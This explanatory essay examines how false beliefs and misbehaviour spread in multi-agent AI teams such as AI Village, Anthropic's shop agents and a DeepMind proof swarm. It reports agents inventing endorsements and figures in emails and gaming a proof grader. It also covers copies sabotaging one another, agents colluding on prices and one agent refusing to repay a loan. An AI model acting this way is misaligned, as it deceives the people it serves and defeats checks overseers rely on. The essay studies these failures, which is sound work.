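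The Claudes tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, across two campaigns. Most contained errors or made-up claims. The Claudes had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Before the second campaign, which promoted a daily word puzzle to games journalists and podcast hosts, no agent had supplied a misleading claim. Sonnet 4.5 still made false claims from the start, telling one channel that it had been a follower for years. The other Claudes began accurately but were making things up after five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the puzzle, Opus wrote that teachers were using it as a warm-up, and 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials. So Sonnet's message in the chat explains why all the Claudes named Heifer, but they would probably have invented some endorsement without it.

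GPT-5 and Gemini are hard to compare with the Claudes because they wrote so little. Most of the Claudes were still accurate at seven emails in the puzzle campaign, and Gemini might have started making things up by its thirtieth. Gemini had access to the same chat and didn't repeat the claim, but GPT-5 did, so the claim spread from Anthropic's models to at least one of OpenAI's. Gemini's accuracy didn't help the team, because the Claudes kept exaggerating the endorsement.

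### How the source of a claim disappears

An agent that has just read a charity's email can reread it in its prompt. After the next memory consolidation, the agent has only its notes, perhaps including a line that Heifer reviewed the tool. When it later shortens those notes, the easiest words to cut are the ones about where the claim came from and how sure the agent was. Its teammates' notes can't independently confirm the claim because they are based on the same agent's message, as with o3's contact list.

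Kozobarich reports that the agents also made a note to mention the supposed validation in all future outreach. This probably made the belief harder to correct. An agent might check a note saying that Heifer validated the tool, but it can follow an instruction to mention the validation without asking whether it is true.

Kozobarich finds that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. After enough rewriting, a phrase like "I verified before reporting" can survive without any record of what the agent verified. Claude Opus 4.5 described the problem this way: "I inherit myself in summary form."

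Losing the source can't be the whole explanation, though, because the staff found Heifer's refusal and Sonnet's "social proof" in the same notes in Opus 4.1's memory. Opus had both in every prompt and still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide, which Tekofsky calls doublethink. Opus didn't notice that its notes conflicted, so a better memory would not have helped.

Consolidation can also remove the source of a true belief. During a run of supposed software bugs, Binksmith told the agents that Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their own errors for faults in the system. Gemini 3 Pro was unconvinced and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but they could not be reproduced. Kozobarich and Horwitz recount in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through rigorous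 testing, and left Binksmith out. It now had the right belief about the bugs, but no record that a person had been right when it was wrong, which would have been useful the next time someone corrected it.

To preserve their past, the agents write onboarding guides, lists of lessons and histories of the Village, but Kozobarich finds that they seldom consult these documents and that the search tool has made little difference. She compares them with the agents in TerraLingua, a study in which agents could leave written artefacts in a simulated world. Information there became more stable when later agents read and reworked the artefacts, but artefacts that went unused did little for the group's memory.

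### Stated intentions to fabricate

Tekofsky found no sign in the Claudes' chains of thought that they had decided to lie about Heifer or to exaggerate. In November 2025, after running 16 models, the Village staff had not noticed any agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. They later found 64 cases of stated intent to fabricate that they had missed, in 109,000 summaries, or about one in 1,700.

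The figure probably understates how often agents fabricate. When 3.7 Sonnet invented engagement numbers for the puzzle, its visible reasoning included only the purpose, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", and no acknowledgment that the numbers were false. A count of stated intentions would probably miss this case, and it would miss most of the Heifer emails.

Summaries also differ from the reasoning they summarise. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that both Geminis' reasoning had become breezy, full of swearing and the phrase "easy peasy", while their chat messages stayed gloomy. They suspect that a smaller model was summarising the reasoning and adding its own tone. If so, a summary might leave out an intention the agent stated, or suggest one it never had. The 64 cases show that some agents knowingly made things up, but they provide little evidence about agents that gradually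 enlarged a claim and may have believed each new version.

### A loan that became a pressure campaign

In the Heifer case, the false claim began with a Claude and grew mostly among Claudes. In an episode from August 2026, the idea came from another developer's model. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana. It had borrowed about 5,000 mana from another user and bet heavily on a tennis player after hallucinating that he had won two major titles. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, it was considering selling at a loss to repay it.

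That afternoon somebody broke into its account and transferred out most of the mana. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose goal was to look after the agents' well-being, started monitoring the messages Opus 4.6 received. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the outside observer floomf2653, reconstructs what followed from the Village's recordings. At 3:24 pm GLM-5.2 announced that Opus 4.6 faced "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". At 3:57 pm Opus 4.6 edited its memory, replacing a note to ignore all spam with one to ignore all pressure over the loan. The next day it refused to repay the loan even if someone gave it the whole amount.

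Many of the people writing to Opus 4.6 wanted it to pay its debt. Once it had classified their messages as pressure, it disregarded their arguments and offers to help. The agents also misread some of the evidence when they later wrote about the affair. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, but three agents drafting a post described these payments as the community spontaneously restoring the balance.

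The idea also changed how Claude Opus 4.5 remembered its own actions. It had passed on a request that Opus 4.6 send its mana to the lender. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two of the three people it had been writing to. The next morning it opened its conversation with the third, found only the request, and did not remember writing it. The message didn't fit the story of a pressure campaign, so Opus 4.5 concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another instance of a pattern it had been counting, and the count by then had reached 66.

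floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led directly to the refusal. The timing supports this, since Opus 4.6 edited its memory 33 minutes after the warning. But a break-in could make any agent defensive, and Opus 4.6 gave another reason for refusing, that repayment would wipe out its balance and contradict its goal. GLM-5.2's assigned role may also have mattered more than its developer. A Claude with the job of protecting other agents might have seen threats in the same messages.

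### Gemini's bugs and its adversary

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drift lasted more than a year. It began in the summer of 2025, during the merchandise contest, when the agent came to believe it was trapped. Tekofsky dates the breakdown to when the chat was closed to viewers, who might otherwise have pointed out its misclicks. In *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, Carrigan explains that Gemini tried to report its bug to the staff but couldn't operate Gmail. It published a plea on Telegraph instead, saying it was "functionally out of the competition". The staff repaired its computer and talked with it until it felt better.

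The habit of blaming the software persisted, and other agents picked it up. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week-long debugging session in which Gemini led the team in documenting 26 bugs, writing confident reports full of technical-sounding names such as "the Phantom Edit Desynchronization". The two observers saw the Claudes come to believe that the environment was broken and so gradually stop attempting tasks they were capable of. At times the agents thought the staff were gaslighting them, and on one occasion they agreed that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

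Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts who watched the Village for many hours, and they describe their account as far from rigorous. They don't count how often a Claude model gave up because of something Gemini had written. Gemini 3 Pro's similar suspicions are even harder to interpret, because it shared both a developer and a chat with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Correction worked for a while. On day 252, in December 2025, Binksmith explained that most of the problems were user error. Gemini named the event "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote in its memory that the failures it had catalogued were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Six months later it had a more elaborate theory, claiming in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto" to have irrefutable proof of an intelligent adversary working through the system.

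The belief that an adversary is causing a problem is harder to test than the belief that a bug is. If a button works on the second try, the bug has gone, but an adversary might have relented or made a mistake. Gemini, for example, believed that someone was blocking its network. When it searched the web for a tool to take down its computer's firewall, the search worked, which should have counted against this theory. Gemini instead concluded that it had got past the blockade by choosing words the adversary didn't filter.

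AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a guest post from later in 2026 that presents Gemini 2.5 Pro as a natural case study of "compounding misalignment". Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users want, and it compounds if each departure makes the next more likely. The term fits Gemini's record because its notes on earlier misclicks shaped how it interpreted the next one. AI Digest's staff also connect its misalignment with despair over tasks it finds impossible, and it seems to find nearly everything an agent has to do impossible.

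### The afternoon the Village talked Gemini round

On 22 June 2026, the staff made Gemini's recovery the whole Village's goal. In their opening message, they told the other agents that Gemini was struggling, gave them remote access to its computer, and asked them to "remain true to what you think is logical and real" (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026). Fifteen models joined, and Claude Opus 4.8 immediately thought that was too many.

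Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be mistaken in believing that an adversary was attacking it. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to take over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to dismantle its firewall, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to stop. Haiku 4.5 tried therapeutic language, Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that it was imagining the adversary, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were ganging up on it and proposed that everyone wait. Gemini 2.5 Pro first responded by proposing to prove the attack with Firestarter, a firewall program abandoned in 2005, but GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 talked it out of that too.

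Simple tests disproved the blockade. Gemini ran curl, a command that fetches a web page, and the page arrived. It also simulated installing a program, which produced no errors. The simulation relies mostly on package lists already stored on the machine, so curl was the better test of the network. GPT-5.4 checked separately through Gemini's computer and found that a download page Gemini believed was blocked loaded normally. Gemini formally retracted the "hostile adversary" framework.

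*Saving Gemini*, the AI Village staff's account, puts the recovery at nine minutes. In the Claude-written summary on the goal page, agents were still reasoning with Gemini an hour after the opening message, so Gemini may have changed its mind before it formally retracted. Later that afternoon, the agents helped Gemini install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network on which it had wanted to publish its manifesto, but several of them typed into the same terminal at once. GPT-5.2 apologised for its stray keystrokes, and Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated agent to stop typing. Gemini used the network to publish its retraction.

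The sources disagree about how long the recovery lasted. The staff found the full correction in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and again a week later. The Claude-written history in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* says that the retraction "didn't hold for long". The staff's evidence is better for the first week, but they also found that Gemini had only gone back to blaming bugs. It accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them. That November it reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then admitted that its own testing was at fault.

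A mixed team clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro here, but the mix of developers may not have mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected the adversary theory too, so seeing through it did not require a model from another developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also worked alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek for weeks while the belief grew. On 22 June, its teammates had an explicit request to help, a warning that something was wrong with Gemini's view, and access to the machine, all of which they had lacked before. With those, fifteen copies of a newer model might have done just as well, and a single copy would have avoided the fight over the keyboard. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro seem less likely to have helped, since they might all have been inclined to blame the software.

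### DeepSeek's points and the power of a peer

DeepSeek-V3.2 both helped and got in the way that afternoon. It had written a series of educational games about censorship, and according to the Claude-written summary it offered them about forty times, even after several agents had asked it to stop. It also offered to write Gemini a manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", a slogan from the weeks of the supposed siege. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to the manifesto, which would have given Gemini a new version of the false story it had just given up.

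A later post on AI Digest's site, subtitled "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing", discussed the two agents' influence on each other. "Numbermaxxing" fits DeepSeek's record. From July to November 2026 its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it pursued this by awarding itself points. One report listed its relationship quality as "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". For about a week it avoided congratulating almost anyone, to protect a percentage it had invented.

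The Claude-written history in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and another GPT model, Luna, repeatedly warned DeepSeek against scoring relationships. DeepSeek apologised, described the scores differently and kept counting. When it claimed to have posted seven technical comments on GitHub, Claude Opus 4.8 found that none had appeared, and DeepSeek cut its own score from 98 to about 30. This specific check led DeepSeek to correct the number, which the general warnings had not done, but it did not stop DeepSeek from keeping score.

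Gemini would have been easy for DeepSeek to enlist. In AI Digest's tally of requests, DeepSeek directs others more per hour than any other agent in #rest, and Gemini agreed to 96% of the 450 requests it received from teammates and followed through on 88%. Nearly all the agents agree to nearly everything, but the follow-through rate suggests that Gemini usually does what it is asked, whether or not the request is a good one.

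A controlled study offers some evidence on whether different models are better at resisting one another's influence. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Aiello (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three language-understanding tasks. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, and Aiello measured how much this shifted the probability of its decision. Models often abandoned their first judgment. Neither size nor consistency when working alone reliably predicted how a model would behave, and small models could overturn the judgments of much larger ones. How far a model moved depended more on its own susceptibility than on how persuasive its peer was.

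Aiello also found that pairing different models increased persuasion in some combinations and reduced it in others. On that evidence, adding another developer's model doesn't by itself protect a team, because the effect depends on which model is persuading which. But the experiment covers a single exchange, whereas Village agents exchange messages with the same teammates for months and write down what they accept. A small shift could matter much more in the Village, or a later conversation could reverse it.

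### Spreadsheets instead of games

An agent with true beliefs can also stop doing what the staff asked. o3, whose invented placeholders had caused the team so much trouble at the park event, was also the worst offender here. Tekofsky describes it ignoring the Village's goals for weeks to work on a master spreadsheet, which reached 856 rows. When each agent was supposed to complete benchmark tasks, o3 instead took charge of the tracking document and logged everyone's progress. It spent so much of the individual goals on such work that the staff couldn't judge whether it would exaggerate its own results.

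GPT-5 had a similar lapse during the games contest, when it spent a day and a half on a scoresheet. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, it was tracking which agents were winning. An agent that is getting nowhere at Minesweeper can easily be drawn to a spreadsheet, because every new row looks like progress. Kozobarich points out more generally that open-ended goals have no scoreboard, so agents make up their own signs of completion and often choose the wrong ones.

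Both agents were OpenAI models, and others from the same family drifted later. When the staff asked the agents to elect a leader in January 2026, all the GPT models instead ran an infrastructure team for the election, which annoyed Gemini. Models from the other families didn't bring them back to the task. The GPT models may share this inclination, or one may have followed another. But Tekofsky's observation of GPT-5.2 suggested that not every GPT drifts this way, and Claude models can also drift without an OpenAI model involved, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

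Agents from different developers can also lead one another away from a goal. The staff once gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from space. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on this by scaling it down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised each other's additions until the hunt included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule that followed the sun through 24 time zones, and o3 started on a flowchart. According to Kozobarich, this took five minutes. Each addition made sense given the one before, but after Gemini's first intervention nobody asked whether the whole plan was feasible.

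The pattern has also appeared outside the Village. Kozobarich cites an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

Goals with a clear end seem to hold agents' attention better. In November 2025 the staff told the agents to start a newsletter on Substack and join the blogosphere. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay by a visitor to the Village, lists ten agents that had set up their newsletters, but calls their adherence to joining the blogosphere "spottier". Starting a newsletter is finished once the page exists, but joining a community of writers means reading and answering other people, which has no clear end.

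Agents also abandon goals by stopping early. Kozobarich reports that when one agent announces it is wrapping up for the day, others tend to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once stopped 80 minutes before the end of the day after a series of broken sessions. It had promised that each one would go better. The Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents.

### The Village as its own subject

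By summer 2026, agents outside #best had produced a large body of work about the Village itself. The projects on AI Digest's DeepSeek page include a yearbook with awards, a dashboard of the agents' contributions and a poem made entirely of lines agents had spoken over 433 days. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the poem, its 60th project, and then a set of 16 questions, one for each agent. On day 433, 8 June, the agents in #best were booking a venue for their event. Another project on the page describes that day as a "historic architectural shift" in the Village's resilience.

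Some of this was probably legitimate. The staff periodically let agents choose their own goals, and a yearbook counts as drift only if its maker was supposed to be doing something else. The evidence of neglect is firmer for 22 June, when everyone's goal was to help Gemini. According to the Claude-written summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept playing the text adventures from the previous goal, and each finished a game. They did so even though every prompt included a reminder of the current goal.

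Agents from every company could write about their shared history, and both Claude and DeepSeek models did so at length. The mix of model families doesn't seem to have discouraged this, and having other agents as readers may have encouraged it. The largest of these works is a "memory palace" by Opus 4.6, with 44,363 rooms for events, conversations and reflections on memory. The staff found that many of its memories were distorted or missing, so an agent that relied on it to learn the Village's history would pick up its errors.

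## Teams built from copies of one model

The drift described so far occurred in a team of models from different developers, but teams of copies drift too. At Anthropic, a shopkeeper agent and the agent managing it ran on the same Claude model, and they sometimes spent whole nights congratulating each other. Researchers have also had copies work on mathematics, software and the records of an invented company, but none of them gave the same job to a mixed-model team for comparison.

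### A shopkeeper and its manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. A single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set the prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

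Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claudius was given a manager, Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claudius dealt with customers and suppliers. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. Cash announced that it would approve every financial decision and that nothing could be sold at a margin below 50%. A third agent, Clothius, made T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic does not say which model Clothius ran on, so only Claudius and Cash are known to have been copies of the same model.

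After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the leniency may have shifted from discounts to refunds, which cost the shop more because they return the full price. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying totals, so it's unclear whether Cash saved the shop any money.

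The shop started to make a profit, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened "in spite of the CEO". It gives more credit to a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Claudius also had better tools by then, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for its stock. Cash may not have caused all of the fall in discounts either, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

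Staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents, left unsupervised, had stopped discussing snacks and chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash declared an ultimate final achievement, and Claudius replied that Cash's message was the absolute pinnacle of achievement. They summed up almost 13 hours of work as $527 and an infinite pipeline. Anthropic compares this behavior with a "spiritual bliss" state it had already described in its documentation for Claude 4, and says that more aggressive prompting eventually stopped these conversations.

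This looks like a weakness that two copies would reinforce in each other. But Village agents from three developers talked one another into a scavenger hunt across 24 time zones in five minutes. The Village also stops running overnight, so its agents have had less opportunity to continue like this for 13 hours.

### Checkers that share the maker's weaknesses

Anthropic writes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and that this makes sense because they ran on the same model. In one case, an engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Neither agent saw a problem, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled it. Few people know this law, and a manager running on another developer's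 model might have missed it too.

A better example is a document forged by reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who tested the shop in their newsroom for three weeks and faked a board resolution. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, Claudius and Cash both accepted it without question. Cash was supposed to be the safeguard against such tricks. The shop gave away nearly all its stock and lost more than $1,000. In the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the reporters call this a boardroom coup.

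The shared model may not be the main reason. Anthropic also suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. Other developers train their models to be helpful too. In the Village, agents from several developers agreed to 96% of o3's recorded requests, while Cash approved about 89% of Claudius's. The two figures measure different things, but neither suggests that a GPT or Gemini manager would have been much stricter.

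Teams with appointed reviewers have shown a similar weakness. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built a consultancy and a software team from copies of one model and compared each with a single agent on the same model. Their main results come from Claude Opus 4.1. One of the software team's jobs was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. An agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and then approved the work.

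In the consultancy, agents communicated by email and wrote proposals for clients whose goals invited illegal or harmful shortcuts. When some agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so the concerns often didn't reach the agent that wrote the final proposal. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing where they came from. Teams averaged 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more jobs outright, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 22% of the gap they measured with an automated grader.

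But a copy can also be a strict checker. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system whose agents all ran on Claude 4.5 models. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft, and another, the Corroborator, compares it with the source documents. A third, the Critic, judges the argument, and the software gives it no access to the sources. Over 474 small tasks, the Corroborator judged 52% of the drafts it received to be fabricated. When the system was documenting its own features, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row for describing features that did not exist.

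Waites had no control group, and the 52% is based on the Corroborator's own judgments, so it may include false alarms. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The results still show that a model can repeatedly reject a copy's work. A narrower job and documents to check the work against gave the Corroborator an advantage over Cash. Cash had to decide how generous to be, and in the newsroom the document it had was forged.

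In two cases from the Village, what a checker could see and what it had been told to do also seem to have mattered more than whether it shared a model with the agent it was checking. In the saboteur game, one Claude Opus 4.5 caught another with an automated check. In the other case, three agents from two developers believed that o3's contact list existed, although none of them had seen it.

### Five departments and one false record

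Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which each agent saw only part of what was going on, whereas Cash and Claudius had the same information. The post does not name the model, so it is only an assumption that all the agents ran on the same one. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer service, engineering and compliance at the company, Helios Field Services, which had to deal with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical.

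The company's billing system timed the outage with a clock. Past a certain point, Helios owed Clearwater a credit and had to open a review. The outage passed that point, but the agents left the clock stopped. Their explanation of the outage had gradually gone wrong. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that someone had decided to hold an approval. The engineering agent read this and left out the hold. The operations agent read the engineering version and changed the work order to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's record no longer included the cause.

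All five agents had received the decisive evidence in round five, but they wrote five more reports without changing their account. There was no apparent difference between runs with and without pressure from the company's leadership. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift.

That last comparison suggests that the arrangement was at fault, not just the model. However, the single agent differed from the team in two ways, because it had no colleagues and had all the information in one place. Earlier versions of the scenario suggest that the second difference matters. The author writes that when every agent could see the same lasting memo, the company behaved like a group editing one note, and the test became too simple. The author also had to discard several other versions in which the agents behaved well, so the result shows that such a team can drift, but not how often.

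Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a larger test of how well copies share what they know. Groups of four agents on the same Claude model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but on most of these models the copies were bad at telling one another what they knew.

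The Helios record and the Village's Heifer story both drifted steadily in one direction. The Helios agents kept leaving things out of the record until the cause was missing, and the Claudes in the Village kept adding to a supposed endorsement until it covered 100 million people. In both cases, agents relied on a colleague's version when better evidence was available. The night-time chats between Cash and Claudius also kept escalating. These examples suggest that one-way drift happens in both kinds of team.

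### A hundred copies that disagreed

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises a Google DeepMind experiment in which copies of one model were behaving in opposite ways within half an hour. DeepMind gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, and the same instruction not to cheat. The agents could use a public message board and private messages, and each successful solution went into a library that they could all read.

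The agents started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15, when one of them found a way to get false proofs past the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through the library and later through messages, and the swarm "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Nine agents used the trick readily, five used it after some hesitation, and 24 objected. The other 62 never learned of it because the problems ran out so quickly.

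Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 refused to use it, even though they ran on the same model as the 14 that cheated. One objector reported the cheating to the organisers and stopped proving theorems until they restored order. Another denounced it on the message board and called the conference a sham. A third asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. It suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment, however, which may have encouraged it to object.

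The objectors failed to stop the cheating. Nobody was reading the complaints channel at the time, and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The Village agents could sometimes act on their objections. In the saboteur game they could vote out a colleague, though they also voted out innocent ones. A team of copies can produce dissent, but as in a mixed team, that dissent needs some way to take effect.

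### How instructions and context make copies diverge

In the DeepMind swarm, the agents that changed sides had different contexts from agents that were still working on a proof. An agent's context is everything in its prompt at a given moment. Some had seen false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threat to reject them was a bluff. Others had worked honestly on a problem, but a cheater claimed it first. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and an agent then reads its own earlier choices, so a chance difference can grow. It's unclear from the swarm how much of the disagreement came from context and how much from chance.

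Anthropic has tested the effect of instructions more directly. It put three copies of a model to work on the same server and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so their instructions differed by only one word. None of the copies knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's.

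How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes, but in most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 it ended by force or didn't end. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave way, although this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. The agent working in the language Rust had proposed contest criteria that looked neutral but probably favoured Rust.

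Instructions also shift a whole team's behaviour. When Shen and colleagues told some agents in their consultancy to ignore ethics, the team's ethics score fell and its business score rose as the share of agents given this instruction increased.

These results are relevant to the Village, where it is hard to tell a model's habits from those of a single instance. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Binksmith said that the agents' memories offer a glimpse of their "personalities" because each likes to keep track of different aspects of its day. Copies of a single model would probably also develop distinct habits if each kept its own memory for a year.

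### Who assigns the roles

The Village's staff left the agents to divide the work, but Anthropic assigned jobs to Claudius, Cash and Clothius. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, the shopkeeper, which could then concentrate on food and drinks. Cash's job overlapped with Claudius's because both decided how to treat the same customers. This suggests that assigning roles helps more when it divides the work than when it adds a second agent to the same decision.

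Anthropic's software experiments from 2026 are the closest parallel to the Village's approach. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 copies of one model to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams had to organise themselves, some got a list of roles, such as programming and play testing, and some had a chief executive who handed out the work. The different instructions had little effect, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players could hardly understand the controls.

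The choice of model made a greater difference. In teams of 80, the copies of Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and the copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of those changes made it into the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. The Village agents kept separate trackers and left documents unread, much like the weaker teams, so duplicated work doesn't seem to be limited to teams that mix models.

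Copies can also develop their own specialities. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, plus a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. When they ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team used about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the assigned areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. But working together did lead the same model to different flaws, as the two methods had only 12 in common.

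Given the same information, though, copies tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that renders realistic images). These agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar problems. The Village's agents similarly converged on chess and Minesweeper, but they did not all begin with the same idea.

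Such similarity can cause problems when resources are scarce. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Copies can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. In a simulated market, Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. They matched prices to the penny even without the channel. Agents running rival stores in the Village also helped one another, but they gave technical advice, much of which was wrong.

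*Homo Agenticus*, a Strange Loop Canon essay by the person who ran the Helios experiment, argues that AI agents differ from one another much less than people do. It also calls them poor auditors, because they accept the terms of any objection and don't stand their ground. If so, adding other developers' models would bring less variety than hiring different people would. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes.

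### What else differed between the teams

The models were only one of many differences between these teams and the Village.

| Team | Model | Who set the roles | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Models from several developers | Mostly the agents | Since April 2025 |
| Claudius and Cash | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Anthropic | Months |
| DeepMind swarm | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nobody | 84 minutes until the problems ran out |
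| Helios Field Services | Not named | The blog's author | At least six rounds |
| Consultancy and software team | Mainly Claude Opus 4.1 | The researchers | One task at a time |
| Game-building teams | One of five Claude models per team | Varied by design | 12 hours |

The tasks put different pressures on the agents. Claudius's customers were trying to trick it, and the DeepMind agents were competing for a limited supply of problems. A Village agent raising money for charity had little to gain from cheating, although it could still deceive itself. If the Village had used a leaderboard and a faulty grader, its mixed team might have split as the Gemini copies did.

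The effect of hierarchy is harder to judge. Cash had formal authority over Claudius, while o3 took charge of the Village team without being appointed. Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and connections of 90 consultancies and found that structure made little difference to the gap between teams and single agents. This is some reason to think a chain of command matters less than it appears to, but all their teams worked on short written proposals rather than projects lasting weeks.

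The scaffolds differed too. Claudius had to ask a human before buying anything and had an inventory system that recorded its costs. Village agents rely mostly on their own notes. The DeepMind agents shared a library of accepted work, which helped them learn from one another until the false proofs began to spread through it.

The number of agents can change a result in ways that are hard to predict. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a bias that a single model already had, or create a new one, depending on the size of the group. According to City St George's, a university in London, the agents met in random pairs and earned a reward when both picked the same word. They saw only their own recent encounters and did not know they belonged to a group. Choosing words is far simpler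 than running a shop, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a pair like Claudius and Cash would behave like a hundred Geminis, or like the 27 agents in the Village.

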